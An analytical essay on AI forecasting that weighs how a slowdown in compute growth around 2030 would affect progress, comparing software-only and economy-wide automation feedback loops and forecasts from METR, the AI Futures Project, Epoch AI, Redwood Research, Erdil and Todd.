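One commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to set up the infrastructure for a much larger system, find enough data and learn to use the system without ruining an expensive run. A system finished in 2029 may therefore produce its best models a year or two later. Edelman made a similar point in 2025, when she believed OpenAI already had far larger clusters than it had used for training.

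Algorithms would also keep improving for a while, because researchers with a fixed number of chips would run out of good experiments only gradually. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

In METR's model, the rate of progress halves somewhat sooner. Its equation for algorithms has the same form as the one above, with *β* between 0.3 and 1. If research inputs stop growing, the rate halves once algorithms become twice as efficient (if *β* is 1) or ten times as efficient (if *β* is 0.3). If efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, as METR estimates, this takes between seven months and two years. Further automation of research, which the calculation leaves out, would lengthen this time.

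Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms adjust immediately, reasoning that the real adjustment takes only months when compute is growing fast. This assumption is reasonable for a forecast that runs into the 2030s, but it makes the forecast too pessimistic about the first years after a slowdown.

The lag matters for the financing dispute because developers would keep releasing much better models for two or three years after compute growth slowed. If those models brought in enough revenue, spending could pick up again before progress visibly slowed. The lag also means that benchmark scores in 2030 would be a poor guide to whether scaling had stopped, and that chip orders would show it sooner.

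### The software-only loop

A ceiling on spending would matter much less if AI could improve itself without many more chips. AI systems doing research would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and smarter systems, and the cycle would repeat.

More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much the extra researchers add and how much harder each improvement is to find. The estimate here uses the midpoints of METR's ranges and assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers. With no extra chips for experiments, twice as many researchers get only about 16% more research done in the same time. The next doubling of efficiency takes about 57% more research than the last, because the easier ideas have already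 been found. It therefore takes about 1.4 times as long (1.57/1.16), and the loop slows down.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, adds research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces more research progress from the same chips. But if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, while in some of the others progress stalls until the developer gets more compute.

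AI models' research taste may be improving quickly. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But much of real research has no such answers, at least until someone runs an expensive experiment.

Erdil gives this loop about a 10% chance of causing a sharp acceleration within a decade of April 2025. He defines a sharp acceleration as algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few months in a row, while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He doubts that research is much easier to automate than other remote work, because research is full of messy details that coding tests leave out. He also expects experiments and data to become bottlenecks, and notes that many important algorithms work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them on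 small systems.

Erdil concedes that these arguments aren't very strong, and says the acceleration would be about as likely as not if they failed. His 10% estimate therefore implies roughly a 20% chance that they fail.

Even people who expect automated AI research to accelerate itself think it needs a lot of compute. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company devotes 35% of its compute to research experiments and only 5–10% to running the AI researchers. Limits on how much research can happen in parallel could also delay a runaway acceleration, even after AI has automated the research, according to a July 2026 report highlighted in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. However many AI researchers there are, an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it to finish.

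AI research could still become almost fully automated without a runaway loop. METR's model excludes such a loop by design, yet its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. At the midpoints of the model's ranges, reaching that level from the start of 2026 requires about two million times as much effective compute. With compute growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and algorithms improving fivefold a year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so the increase would take less than six years.

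If compute growth fell to 1.5 times a year in 2030, and algorithms slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow only threefold a year. But most of the growth would already have happened by then, so on this rough calculation, AI would reach 99% automation around the end of 2033 instead of autumn 2031. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. But his description of a wall includes compute and staff growth slowing in about 2030, along with a lack of new ideas and of useful ways to spend resources.

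### The broad loop

Erdil thinks a different feedback loop is much more plausible, in which AI automates work throughout the economy, output rises, and the extra output pays for more chips, factories and power plants, which allow more automation. This could remove the ceiling entirely, because the economy paying for compute would be growing very fast.

Economic growth could finance faster compute growth only after a great deal of automation. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all work at negligible cost, and all workers move to the remaining work. If every kind of work is essential, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). The table is based on that rise happening over ten years, with compute spending at a fixed share of output and price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 each year.

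| Share of all work automated over ten years | Output at the end | Growth in output per year | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 2.2 times |

Even automating half of all work would raise compute growth only from 1.4x to 1.5x a year. Until automation goes much further, compute spending can grow quickly only by taking a larger share of output, and that increase has to be funded by revenue and investors.

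Full automation of remote work wouldn't be enough to start the loop either. Remote jobs account for 46% of US wages, so by the same rule, automating all of them would raise output to at most 1.85 times its current level. Physical work would then limit further growth until robots could do it. The rule is too strict in some ways, since AI might invent better machines and customers can switch to whatever has become cheaper. But the broad loop would still start late, and Erdil says it is no reason to expect full automation of remote work much sooner.

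Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the same pattern in a far more detailed model. In the model, growth accelerates most after AI has automated a large part of the economy, and the gains take roughly a decade to arrive. GATE also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, which makes the loop easier to start than it would be in practice.

Sevilla and Edelman discuss economic growth of 10% a year by 2035, which they know most economists would consider insane. If compute spending kept pace with an economy growing that fast, compute would grow by a factor of 1.54 a year, and a 1,000-fold increase would take 16 years.

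### What forecasters expect now

Many people with short timelines expect AI to take over its own development before money or chips run short, so their forecasts don't depend on AI revenue paying for compute throughout the 2030s.

One method in the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, for example, starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that they work twice as fast as they would without AI, and that this gain over their unaided speed doubles every five months. He estimates that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in spring 2028.

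The evidence for the present speedup is poor. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in an internal survey, while a METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself thought was too low. Even if the true figure were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the same method would put the date in early 2030, about when compute growth might begin to slow. Keeping his original estimate of the speedup but doubling the five months to ten also moves the date to around the start of 2030.

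The AI Futures Project also estimates when the automated-coder milestone will arrive by extrapolating the leading developer's revenue to the level the project expects at that point, using revenue as a measure of what AI can do. The forecast still depends on continued investment until about 2028, but recent deals have already covered much of it.

The group expects compute growth to slow. In its December 2025 model, slower growth in compute and staff made the median date about a year later than in its previous model, and including the compute that experiments need delayed it by about another year. In METR's approximation of the group's projection, compute grows by a factor of 2 a year in 2030, and that factor falls steadily to 1.25 in 2058.

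That slowdown is gentle. Annual growth doesn't fall to Todd's 1.5 times until about 2049, so compute grows 1,000-fold in the 11 years after 2030, rather than the 17 it would take at Todd's rate. If the money runs out, the group's later dates are probably too early, but its near-term dates would hardly change. By the middle of 2032, the slowdown in METR's series leaves a developer with roughly half the compute it would have had at a steady 2.6 times a year, which sets it back by less than a year.

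A compute slowdown would affect the chance that automation arrives late more than the chance that it arrives early. One AI Futures Project forecaster gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That leaves a 40% chance that it has not arrived by January 2030, after which compute could be growing slowly. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the long tail of late dates partly to slower growth in compute and staff. These forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

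Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate its own research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. This is a short timeline by most standards, but it leaves a more than 70% chance that full automation comes later or not at all.

Todd gives about a 40% chance to a fast path, on which AI transforms the world within the next few years, and 30% to a medium path, on which progress slows from about 2029 but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including a long path on which AI gets very good at well-defined tasks but stays poor at open-ended ones for decades. Todd says these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, and they exclude the possibility of a major deliberate pause.

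Under that split, who pays for compute in the 2030s matters little on the fast path but is important on the others, which have a combined probability of 60%. On the medium path, just a few more years of rapid scaling could be enough to reach full automation. On the long path, AI would probably earn too little from open-ended work to pay for scaling, and it isn't clear that more compute would fix the problem.

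Financing matters in almost all of Erdil's scenarios. His April 2025 forecast puts the median for full automation of remote work at around 2045. He gives the software-only loop very little chance, so he expects compute and data to have to grow alongside research until full automation. AI companies would have to pay for that growth through the 2030s largely by selling partial automation.
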